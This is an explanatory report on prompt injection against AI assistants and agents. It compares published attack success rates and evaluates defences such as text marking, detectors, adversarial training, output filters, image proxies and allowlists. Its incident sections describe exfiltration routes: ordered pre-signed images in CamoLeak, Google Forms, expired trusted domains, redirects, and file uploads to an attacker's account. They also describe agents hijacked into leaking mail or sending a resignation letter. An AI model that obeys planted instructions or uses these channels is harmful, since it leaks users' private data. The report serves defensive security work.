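Most benchmarks also count harms other than data leaks. AgentDojo, released in 2024, has agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. It also records whether the agent finishes the user's task, since a defence could stop every attack by making the agent do nothing. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences, but its attacks are dated. PromptArmor, the company that made the newer benchmark *FrontierBreach*, argues that existing tests rely on methods that no longer work on the leading models.

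A fixed set of attacks makes models easy to compare but can make a model look safer than it is. Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of plainly worded attack on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it leaked nothing in 200 runs. When they reworded the request without changing what it asked for, it leaked the secret in 40 percent of runs. A repeat of the experiment gave 32 percent, so small differences between such figures mean little.

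Results also depend on whether the test covers the model alone, which OpenAI sells to programmers, or a finished product such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not leak the secret in any of 48 valid trials, but Rahman and Kim could not tell which safeguard was responsible. Having no leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of about 6 percent.

### Rates for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests with a fixed set of attacks and with an attacker that learns. The fixed set contains 1,804 attacks that each worked on several leading models in public hijacking competitions held by the security company Gray Swan. The learning attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by practising. PromptArmor's benchmark tests Fable 5.1's successor and two rivals on office tasks, into which PromptArmor's software inserts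 attacks based on the company's own research.

| Test | Model | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed set | Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 1 | 0.1% |
| Gray Swan's fixed set | Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 15 | 1.0% |
| Shade, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | Practised on the same scenarios, against earlier Claude models | 200 per scenario | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
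| Stronger Shade, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | Trained for longer on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade, control of a screen | Claude Fable 5.1 | Practised on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Fable 5.1 | No, testers developed the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
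| FrontierBreach | Gemini 4 Carbon | Attacks generated in advance | k = 5 | 2.4% |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks generated in advance | k = 5 | 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach | Claude Fable 5.2 | Attacks generated in advance | k = 5 | 10.0% |

The notation k = 5 normally means five attempts. All the Fable 5.1 figures exclude the protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds in its products.

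How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the attacker. The two versions of Shade each had 200 attempts at the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, the older version succeeded in 2.7 percent of attempts and the stronger one in 90.9 percent. Testing with only the older version would have made the model look fairly safe.

Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know the system in such detail, and each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. This is a fair point about an agent that a company has built for its own use, but a weaker one about a mass-market assistant, because anyone can open an account and practise there. Radware's researchers failed several times with ChatGPT's Deep Research in a test mailbox, where no victim could have seen the attempts.

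The proportion of attempts that succeed is the relevant measure for a criminal who sends one email to thousands of people. A spy targeting one company can keep trying, so the proportion of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds is closer to that company's risk.

Comparisons between developers are less reliable. On Gray Swan's fixed set, the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after fifteen attempts. Most others were between 24 and 53 percent. Claude did far better than these models on that set, but on FrontierBreach two Gemini 4 models and GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2. The two tests used different model versions and different attacks. FrontierBreach's margins of error, about four percentage points either way for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, are also too wide to rank those two. PromptArmor sells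 security services and Anthropic sells Claude, so each has some interest in its own result. Both tests still found large differences between models. On FrontierBreach, 91.4 percent of the attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5.

OpenAI reports separate figures for direct and indirect attacks, and the leaks in this report come from indirect ones. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks generated by an attacking model called GPT-Red, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time. For the later GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores as 99.99 percent robustness to direct attacks and 97.13 percent to indirect ones, which means 2.87 percent of indirect attacks succeeded. These figures are averages over attempts,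 so they don't show how likely an attacker with many tries at one target would be to succeed.

OpenAI's earlier testing was narrower. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks OpenAI already knew about, and only on connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services.

### A hundred tries at 1 percent

A success rate of 1 percent sounds low, but over 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

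1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. Anthropic's published figures make it possible to check how well this kind of sum works in practice.

In February 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that involve controlling a screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight tries and come close to 100 percent long before the 200th. The 17.8 percent is probably an average over easy targets, where attacks succeed early, and hard ones, where repeated attempts mostly keep failing.

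Estimates that assume each attack succeeds independently are closer to the measured rate when success rates are low and attempts are few. Claude Fable 5 failed 0.6 percent of the time on a single attack from Gray Swan's fixed set. On that assumption, it would fail at least once in fifteen attacks 8.6 percent of the time, and the measured figure was 6.5 percent.

The calculation can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success. For one family of reworded attacks on GPT-4o, Rahman and Kim found that a single wording, picked at random, worked 52 percent of the time. If the wordings succeeded independently, at least one would work 77 percent of the time with two tries and 89 percent with three, but the measured figures were 82 and 96 percent. There were only five wordings to choose from, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other attacks.

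### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text not to obey. Microsoft's Spotlighting changes the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout. The software can put random markers before and after the text, insert a special character between all its words, or convert the whole text into a code that the model can read. The system prompt then tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. The markers are random because an attacker who could predict the closing marker could write it into an email and make the rest of the message look trusted.

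In Microsoft's own experiments in 2024, Spotlighting reduced attack success from above 50 percent to below 2 percent, but those attacks were not designed to defeat it. *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper, tested twelve published defences, including Spotlighting, with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites the 2025 paper as a warning against fixed benchmarks.

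Rahman and Kim got a similar result with a defence that keeps trusted and untrusted text in separate channels. GPT-4o still leaked the secret in 38.8 percent of runs, about the same as with no defence. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding, from looking inside models, that a passage's style influenced the models more than its label did.

Rules about the secret itself also had uneven effects. Removing the instruction to keep it confidential raised the leak rate only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent, which is within the normal variation between runs, so the instruction apparently made little difference. A stricter rule that forbade disclosure in any form eliminated leaks. A developer who instead lists specific forbidden behaviours has to guess what the next attacker will ask for. When Rahman and Kim kept such a list but removed the ban on disclosure in any form, the leak rate rose to 48.8 percent.

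### Detectors and false alarms

A detector checks incoming text before the model acts on it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and was trained on known injections in several languages. A Microsoft classifier of this kind missed the EchoLeak email. Ravia noted that developers had few real injections to train on.

Microsoft has since helped to fill that gap with LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which participants emailed a simulated mail assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user had not asked for. The organisers protected the assistant with defences including Spotlighting and a detector, and contestants could revise an email after seeing it fail. More than 800 people submitted over 370,000 prompts, or roughly 450 each. Many are presumably close variants of one another, but a determined attacker also works this way. Training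 a detector only on finished, successful attacks would leave out the attempts that led up to them.

Even a very accurate detector has trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose an organisation's assistants read a million items, of which 10 are hostile, and a detector catches 99 percent of hostile items and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. The alarms would be

true alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

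Only about one alarm in 500 would be real. An employee who spent a minute on each alarm would need more than two weeks to find the ten real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless item in 100,000.

Ten in a million is realistic for the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight pages per million, few of them aimed at stealing data. But if one message in a thousand were hostile in an inbox under deliberate attack, about one in six of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

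Published tests seldom include enough harmless material to establish how often a detector raises false alarms. In Rahman and Kim's study, a separate detector caught every reworded attack and raised no false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below even 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 600 harmless items with no alarms.

An organisation could use two detectors and act only when both raise an alarm. If their mistakes were independent, the million items would produce about 25 false alarms instead of 5,000, and the pair would still catch 98 percent of attacks. But an attacker would then need to fool only one of them. In Anthropic's auto mode, either of two layers can intervene. Injection probes check tool results for planted instructions, and the second layer checks the model's tool calls before they go ahead. An attack has to get past both, but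 each layer adds false alarms.

In Anthropic's browser test, auto mode stopped all 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1. Its probes alone did less well against the stronger version of Shade, cutting the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.9 to 12.8 percent. That is a large improvement for a user who receives a single hostile file. But with 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

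The response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. Blocking a harmless email because of its wording may make the user miss an important message. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe software that tries to repair the task instead. When a tool returns some text, AgentSentry reruns the agent's next step with a cleaned copy of that text, without carrying out any of the test actions. If the agent no longer proposes its original action, the untrusted text, not the user, probably prompted it. The software then removes the instructions, keeps the useful information and lets the agent continue.

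On AgentDojo, with three families of attack and three models, no attack succeeded against AgentSentry, while the best competing defence let through 1.5 to 7.3 percent of attacks, depending on the model. Agents under attack still completed 76 percent of their users' tasks. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2.1 to 5.2 percent of harmless cases. In a million such cases, that would mean at least 20,000 false alarms, far too many for a system that sent every alarm to a person. The rate is more tolerable for AgentSentry because the agent can usually carry on after an intervention, although the repeated runs take time and computing power.

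### Training models to ignore planted commands

Detectors and markings do not change the model itself, but developers can also train it on examples in which a document contains a command that the user never gave, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. SecAlign, a published method, uses pairs of answers, one that follows the planted command and one that ignores it, and trains the model to prefer the second. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on an agent with tools, and the agent still leaked the secret in 32.5 percent of runs. The model probably learns to ignore commands that resemble those in its training, so an attacker may get past this training by writing a command that looks like part of the user's task.

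One remedy is to keep producing new attacks and train the assistant on them. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, which has to handle any page or email a user might open. In December 2025 the company described an attacking model it had trained by trial and error. The model generates a planted instruction, receives a simulation of how the browser agent would respond, and revises the instruction over several rounds. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked.

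In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. After training, the updated agent recognised the email as an injection and told the user. GPT-Red, the more recent attacking model, learned by playing against other models and being rewarded for the attacks it found. Such a program can search far more widely than a human team, but outsiders may still find attacks it missed.

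Newer models resist better, at least on the same test. Attacks on a browser agent without safeguards succeeded 50.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8 and 5.9 percent against Mythos Preview, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's May 2026 card. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5 percent. An earlier set of browser attacks had succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 only 1.3 percent of the time. Harder attacks probably explain some of the difference between Sonnet 4.6's two results, and a difference in safeguards may explain the rest.

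It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from training against injection and how much from the models' greater general capability. Greater capability helps against clumsy attacks. In Rahman and Kim's first experiment, a small Llama model leaked in 19.5 percent of runs, GPT-4o mini in 10 percent and GPT-4o in none. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful model than Opus 5, resisted both versions of Shade better. The stronger version succeeded in 19.5 percent of attempts against Sonnet 5, compared with 90.9 percent against Opus 5.

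A better-trained model protects users only when it answers the request itself. Anthropic's separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology misuse route some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, and coding tasks often trigger the cybersecurity classifier. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64 percent of requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. Shade failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

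That comparison may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier doesn't choose requests at random and may let through the weaker attacks. Even so, a safeguard against one kind of misuse sent most of these requests to a model that was easier to hijack. On Gray Swan's fixed set, attacks succeeded at about the same low rate whichever model answered. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

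## What does filtering the assistant's output prevent?

Training and detection make an assistant less likely to follow planted instructions. Output filters are meant for cases where it follows them anyway and its answer contains an image or link that would send private data out. An answer passes through several programs before the user sees it. One converts the model's Markdown into HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. Another may delete parts of the HTML. The browser then lays out the page and requests any pictures, sometimes through a server that fetches them. A vendor can put a filter at any of these stages.

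| Filter | What it examines | When it acts | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing outside images and links | The addresses in the answer | Before display | The display contains no outside address that the filter recognised |
| Cleaning HTML | The types of element on the page | Before display | The page contains no element of a forbidden type |
| Scanning for secrets | The wording of the answer | Before display | The answer contains no listed string in its original form |
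| Proxy with signed image addresses | The signature on each address | When the browser requests an image | The vendor signed that exact address earlier |
| Content security policy | Mainly the server's name and the type of item | Just before the browser makes a request | The browser loads no image directly from an unlisted server |

Only the scanner has to classify text as private or not. The other filters work equally well no matter how the attacker words the instructions. But their guarantees are narrow, and most of the leaks described below went through something they did not cover.

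### Removing images and links

The strictest filter removes every image and link. Microsoft offers it in Copilot Studio, a product companies use to build their own agents, and Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* gives preventing data theft as the reason to use it. The user sees a short notice in place of an image or link, stating that the organisation's policy restricts the content.

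Salesforce's Agentforce removes only the web addresses that are not on a trusted list. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the chat window shows a placeholder instead of each removed address. The browser then has no image to request, and the user has no link to click. This also makes phishing harder, because the attacker can't link to a fake login page.

Google lists Markdown cleaning and the removal of suspicious URLs among the protections it built into Gemini. Gemini's display never loads outside images, but it shows outside links unless Google already knows they are malicious. An attacker can therefore use a newly registered domain that isn't on any blocklist yet. According to Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, the security company reported this gap on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to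 fix. Google has a reasonable case, since it is hard to check the answers of an assistant that searches the web without linking to its sources. The user also has to click a link for it to leak data, although the link's visible text can hide what its address contains.

Checkmarx had less success with Microsoft, which closed its report on 4 November without a fix. The report showed Copilot Chat leaking a secret key through an image, with no click needed once the answer appears. Microsoft replied that the attack required several unusual steps by the user and did not work reliably. Yet in July Microsoft had written that it blocks image leaks deterministically and looks for variants of each reported flaw.

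A filter can also check where a link came from. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a filter for the company's workplace assistant that keeps a link if a trusted tool returned it, it leads to a trusted domain, or the user supplied it. Administrators choose how closely a link must match what the tool returned. An exact match keeps only the original address, so the model can't add private data to the end of it. A domain match also keeps any address the model makes up on the same domain, which removes much of the protection against leaks.

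Glean always exempts some hosts from its filter, such as font servers and programming interfaces, because answers that contain code would break without them. Somebody has to check what each exempted host does with the requests it receives. Administrators can also set the filter to only record untrusted links, which may help an investigator later but doesn't stop a leak.

### Cleaning before the browser acts

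Web developers were cleaning HTML long before chatbots, because a stranger's comment could contain a script that the browser would run. The standard tools concentrate on code that runs, so they can leave a picture in place and still work as intended, because a picture doesn't run code.

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes an attack that got past an output filter. GitLab Duo is an assistant on GitLab, a site where programmers store and review code. Duo passed its answers through DOMPurify, a widely used filter that keeps images, forms and links by default. When the victim asked an ordinary question about a file, instructions hidden in a public project made Duo collect code from the victim's private project and put it into an image address.

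Duo also displayed its answers line by line as the model wrote them. Markdown has a notation for code samples, which the browser should show as plain text. A program that has received only part of an answer can't always tell whether an image tag is part of a code sample, and Duo sometimes rendered HTML too early. SearchLeak exploited a similar fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot a year later. Varonis recommends cleaning an answer as it appears. The program then has to hold back any fragment that might be the start of an image, which slightly delays that part of the answer.

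Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025. GitLab fixed it by stopping Duo from displaying images or forms that point outside GitLab's domain, and the researchers confirmed that their attack had stopped working.

Notion AI, which edits documents in the workplace program Notion, asked for the user's approval too late. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a test in which a job applicant's CV contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for help updating a list of candidates, the assistant inserted an image whose address contained the whole document, including salary expectations. Notion asked whether the user trusted the outside site, but refusing didn't prevent the leak because Notion had already saved the edit and the browser had already requested the image.

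PromptArmor reported this on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other organizations. HackerOne closed the report as not applicable five days later, apparently before Notion had seen it. PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026, and Notion had a fix running that night.

Filters must also recognise every notation that the display can render. Microsoft's filter missed one in EchoLeak, as Reddy and Gujral record. Filtering after the conversion to HTML is safer, because the different Markdown notations for an image have by then all become the same type of element. The filter must still cover other elements that make a browser contact a server, such as frames that load another page and style rules that load a background picture. PromptArmor found that Agentforce's filter covers both. As with Markdown, it is safer to permit a short list of elements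 and delete the rest.

### Loading images through a proxy

GitHub uses a proxy called Camo to fetch outside images in its users' documents and pass them on, so that browsers don't contact outside servers. When somebody saves a page with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with one on the proxy and adds a signature, a code that only GitHub can calculate. As SecurityWeek explains, the proxy fetches the image only if GitHub signed its address. A model can't sign an address it makes up while answering, so the proxy rejects the request.

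This did not protect GitHub Copilot Chat, the site's assistant for programmers. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, a researcher found in June 2025 that an attacker could have GitHub sign a set of addresses in advance. Hidden instructions then made Copilot leak private text through its choice of which signed images to display, and in what order. GitHub had signed every address, and none of them contained private data. If an attacker has *N* signed addresses to choose from, each request can convey up to

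log₂ *N* bits

With 64 addresses, each image request can reveal six bits, enough for one character of a typical key, so a 40-character key would take 40 images. The images were transparent and one pixel in size, so the victim would not have seen them. In the tests, Copilot leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project and searched the victim's code for cloud credentials.

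GitHub fixed the leak by 14 August by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. A proxy could instead fetch each image when it signs the image's address, then serve only the stored copy. The attacker's server would then receive no request when somebody read the answer, so the attacker could learn nothing from the order of the images.

A proxy that fetches any address, signed or not, does not prevent leaks. It hides the reader's network address from the image's owner but still delivers the private data, much as Microsoft's own permitted servers did in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

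### Searching answers for secrets

Secret scanners compare text with known patterns, such as the fixed length and opening letters of many cloud services' keys, or the check digit in payment card numbers. They are good at catching accidents, such as a programmer about to publish a file with a password in it, but much weaker when an attacker controls what the model writes.

The model can rewrite a secret before putting it into an address, as it did in ShadowLeak. The code that left GitLab Duo was also encoded. A scanner can undo common encodings, but a model can follow almost any rewriting rule an attacker can describe. Even a scanner that could undo them all would miss CamoLeak, because each request conveyed only one character and the secret never appeared in any address. A scanner can also recognise a card number by its pattern, but many secrets, such as a lawyer's advice or a medical result,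 look like any other text.

One way around this is to hide the data from the model. Salesforce has a masking feature that replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model, so the model can't encode them. PromptArmor recommends masking and lists ten types of data that the feature can recognise by pattern, including names, phone numbers and passport numbers. But a Salesforce privacy FAQ, still available in December 2025, stated that masking was disabled for Agentforce, so administrators should check whether it works for their agents. Masking by pattern also misses the lawyer's advice, and it prevents the agent from reasoning about the values it hides.

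A filter that blocks outside images only has to check whether an address leads outside. If it does, the filter blocks the request, whether the address contains a password, an encoded medical record or nothing private. This check is easier than recognising a secret and has fewer possible answers, so developers can test the filter much more thoroughly.

This filtering also blocks images that users want, such as a product photograph from a manufacturer's site or a chart from a news article. The assistant can still show images that the vendor stores itself, as GitLab Duo does, so the loss is modest for an assistant that mainly works with text. Losing links is a bigger problem. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warns that agents may no longer be able to send people to outside feedback forms or another company's documentation until an administrator approves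 the site.

As a compromise, some vendors ask users to confirm before loading outside images. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* reports that Continue, an open-source coding assistant, began doing this. Its developers released the change on 21 August 2025, one day after VerSprite reported the leak. Users can still see images, but they have to judge addresses that may contain long, meaningless-looking strings. Another coding assistant, Amp Code, had the same flaw that summer. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* still called it one of the most common security problems in AI applications, more than two years after the first reports about ChatGPT.

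### When a trusted domain is unsafe

A content security policy acts after the filters on the answer, just before the browser makes a request. It applies however the model wrote the image, so it can catch images that a Markdown filter missed. It does not normally stop a user from following a link. Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs* describes controls that let administrators choose which types of resource pages may load from each trusted address, so a company can let its agents link to a partner's site without loading images from it.

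The policy fails if an attacker controls a server on its list of permitted servers. In 2025, Noma Security demonstrated an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce through a sales enquiry, which it named ForcedLeak. The attack worked because Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, and which was on sale for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025).

The entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it. A browser only compares names, so it doesn't detect when a domain changes owner. Anyone who maintains such a list therefore has to track when each registration expires and remove domains that are no longer in use.

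Salesforce took back the domain and, according to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, audited its policy before introducing Trusted URLs. From 8 September 2025, an administrator had to approve any outside address that an agent generated or called.

Trusted URLs would not have stopped ForcedLeak if the expired domain had been on the new list too. The audit removed the cause, and the new check reduced the number of other places an agent could send data. The check also gave every customer a list to maintain, which can go out of date as Salesforce's did. TechNadu notes that administrators can approve all subdomains of a site with one entry, and that each entry applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system, not only its agents. PromptArmor advises against such broad entries for any site that hosts material from the public.

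In the Superhuman case, the permitted domain still belonged to Google. Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant, and its policy allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Docs. Google Forms, a survey service, uses the same domain. Willison (2026) explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that a form on that domain can store data it receives through an ordinary page request, the same kind a browser makes to load an image. The attacker could create a form, have the assistant put private data into an image request to that form, and read the data in the form's responses.

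PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack that only required the user to ask for a summary of recent mail, even if the hostile email was unopened. One answer leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40, including financial, legal and medical information.

PromptArmor reported this on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first fix on Tuesday. It extended the fixes to other parts of its products on 18 December, and released more fixes on 11 January 2026 after further findings. PromptArmor praises the speed of the response but doesn't describe the fixes, so it isn't clear whether Superhuman removed the domain from its policy or stopped displaying such images.

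The same route worked again in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a test in which Codex was reviewing a user's email when a planted message made it send the contents of other messages to a Google form. PromptArmor reported the leak on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it. PromptArmor doesn't mention what policy Codex had, so the form may have been needed to get past one or may just have been convenient.

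Administrators may still add the domain without knowing this history. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses the address of Google Docs as its example of a site to trust. The purpose is sensible, since the agent otherwise can't show links to the company's own documents. The instructions don't mention the resource settings, which determine whether images from that domain would also load.

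A domain is safe to permit only if outsiders can't use any service on it to forward data or to store data where they can read it. Few large domains pass this test, because companies such as Google and Microsoft run many services under one name and add new ones. A vendor can avoid the problem by keeping its images on a separate domain that only delivers the vendor's own files, and permitting only that domain.

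### Leaks outside the display

Superhuman's assistant could also search the web and open pages. PromptArmor found that it would open any address, including one that contained text from the user's mail. As in ShadowLeak, the web tool sent the request, so no filter on the displayed output would have stopped it.

Salesforce protected its agents' actions separately. In two August 2025 notices in its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce announced that agents would need a person's confirmation before certain standard actions, such as updating a customer's contact details, resetting a password or adding a comment to a support case. A comment can disclose private data to anyone who can read the case, but it contains no outside address for Trusted URLs to check.

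## What do limits on outbound requests prevent?

When an assistant's web tool can send data out, as Superhuman's could, the vendor can limit the tool's requests. Security engineers call this limit an egress control. Software outside the model checks each outbound request against a rule and blocks any that break it. Blocking a request keeps the private data in it from leaving, even if the model has already followed an attacker's instructions and collected that data.

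Designs differ mainly in how freely the model can choose an address. The table lists four designs, from loosest to strictest.

| Limit | Requests it lets through | Leak it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain allowlist | Any request to a listed site | Data sent straight to an attacker's server | Unlisted sites don't work, and someone has to maintain the list |
| Claude's web-fetch rule | Requests for an address that the user or a web search supplied | Data that the model writes into an address | Claude can't follow links from one page to the next |
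| OpenAI's public-address check | Automatic requests for an address that a web crawler has already recorded | Data that the model writes into an address | Warnings or detours for new and personalised pages |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | No live requests from web browsing | Anything that browsing could reveal to a site's owner | No live web, Deep Research or agent mode |

### Network limits compared with warnings to the model

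In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested at the online marketplace eBay whether limiting requests works better than giving the model a firm instruction. They built an assistant that automatically loads any page a user mentions, and ran it on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. They placed a made-up secret in the model's context and asked for a summary of a page that contained planted instructions to send the secret elsewhere. A server recorded what arrived, so they could count leaks without relying on what the assistant wrote.

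The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88 percent. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In the simplest version of the attack, the first request contained secret data in 97 percent of runs, and the position of the instructions on the page made little difference. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the answer on the screen gave no sign of the attack.

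Lan and colleagues then repeated one version of the attack 30 times with each of several defences.

| Defence | Runs in which the assistant tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 25 | 0 |
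| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking strings in the address | 0 | 0 |

With the allowlist, the assistant followed the attacker's instructions every time but leaked no data. This result is almost entirely due to the set-up, because the researchers deliberately gave the attacker a domain that was not on the list. It confirms that blocking the request in software prevents the leak even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. The test didn't measure how hard it would be to find a gap in a real company's allowlist.

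The other zero results are less convincing. The block on suspicious addresses checked for telltale words and unusual domain endings, which a real attacker would avoid. The results for the two filters are puzzling, because a filter that inspects finished requests should not change how often the model tries to send one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings while the filter was active, but they don't explain how information about the filter could have reached the model. They also suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in a form the word filter did not recognise, but then some of those requests should have got through.

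The paper acknowledges that its set-up favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view, and the system prompt contained little beyond the format for using tools. The paper argues that more capable models could do even worse, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Published tests of Claude and GPT models don't support this as a general rule, since training has made many newer models much harder to hijack. The 88 percent figure therefore can't be applied to current products. The allowlist's advantage should carry over to them, because it doesn't depend on the model.

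### Domain allowlists

An allowlist checks only which site a request goes to, not the rest of the address, where the data would be. As with content security policies, one unsafe site on the list is therefore enough for a leak. Redirects are a further problem for tools that open pages.

A redirect is a site's instruction to go to another address. Many legitimate sites use redirects, for example to count clicks on outgoing links. As OpenAI explains, a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's, so a check of only the first domain can let the request through. The remedy is to check every address in the chain before visiting it.

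Even companies that build these assistants can leave an unsafe redirect in place. The security company Oasis found several weaknesses in Claude's website, and *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) presents them as one chain. According to CPO Magazine, a redirect on claude.com let an attacker disguise a hostile link as a search result for the genuine site. The redirect was used here to lure the victim, but it could also get a hostile link past software that trusts links based on their first domain.

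Data can leak through an allowed site even without a redirect. In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the user's real one, and by default the virtual machine can contact only listed sites. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a leak through one of those sites, Anthropic's programming interface.

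Any customer can use that interface to upload files for Claude to work on. The allowlist checked only that a request was going to Anthropic, not whose account would receive the file. In the test, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded what looked like a harmless guide to analysing them. Instructions hidden in the guide made Cowork upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking the user for approval. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the document, which included financial figures and partial social security numbers.

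PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. In a separate test, a malicious guide for software developers got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records through the same service. One success with each model doesn't show how often the attack would work, but both attacks used the same gap in the list of allowed destinations.

Johann Rehberger found the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* in October 2025. Anthropic first closed his report as out of scope, then accepted it. The flaw was still open when Anthropic built Cowork on the same environment and gave Cowork access to folders on people's own computers. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine to restrict file access, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork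 AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

If Cowork depended on Anthropic's interface, leaving it off the list would have been hard. A narrower rule that allowed uploads only to the user's own account would have stopped this leak and kept the service available. Such rules take more work than a list of names, because somebody has to understand what each service does with a request and write a rule for it.

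Smaller mistakes can also make a list of permitted sites broader than intended. Anthropic offers developers a tool that lets Claude read web pages, and they can restrict it to chosen domains. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and that letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "a", can make a hostile domain look identical to a familiar one. Willison considered these domain limits a much stronger protection than the tool's other rules, provided that none of the permitted sites can be used to leak data, which he called "a tricky proposition".

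A short list of allowed sites suits an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions from one company's manuals, but not a general research assistant, because nobody can list in advance every site that might hold an answer. OpenAI expects that asking the user about each unlisted site would cause frequent false alarms and teach people to click through them, so it checks individual addresses instead of whole sites. Anthropic's web-fetch tool also checks individual addresses, but by a different rule.

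### Claude's rule against addresses the model composes

Anthropic introduced its web-fetch tool for developers in September 2025. The tool's central rule is that Claude may not open an address it has made up. If a planted instruction tells Claude to add the user's salary to an address and open the result, the software blocks the request because only Claude has supplied that exact address. It does so regardless of the site's reputation or how Claude has disguised the salary.

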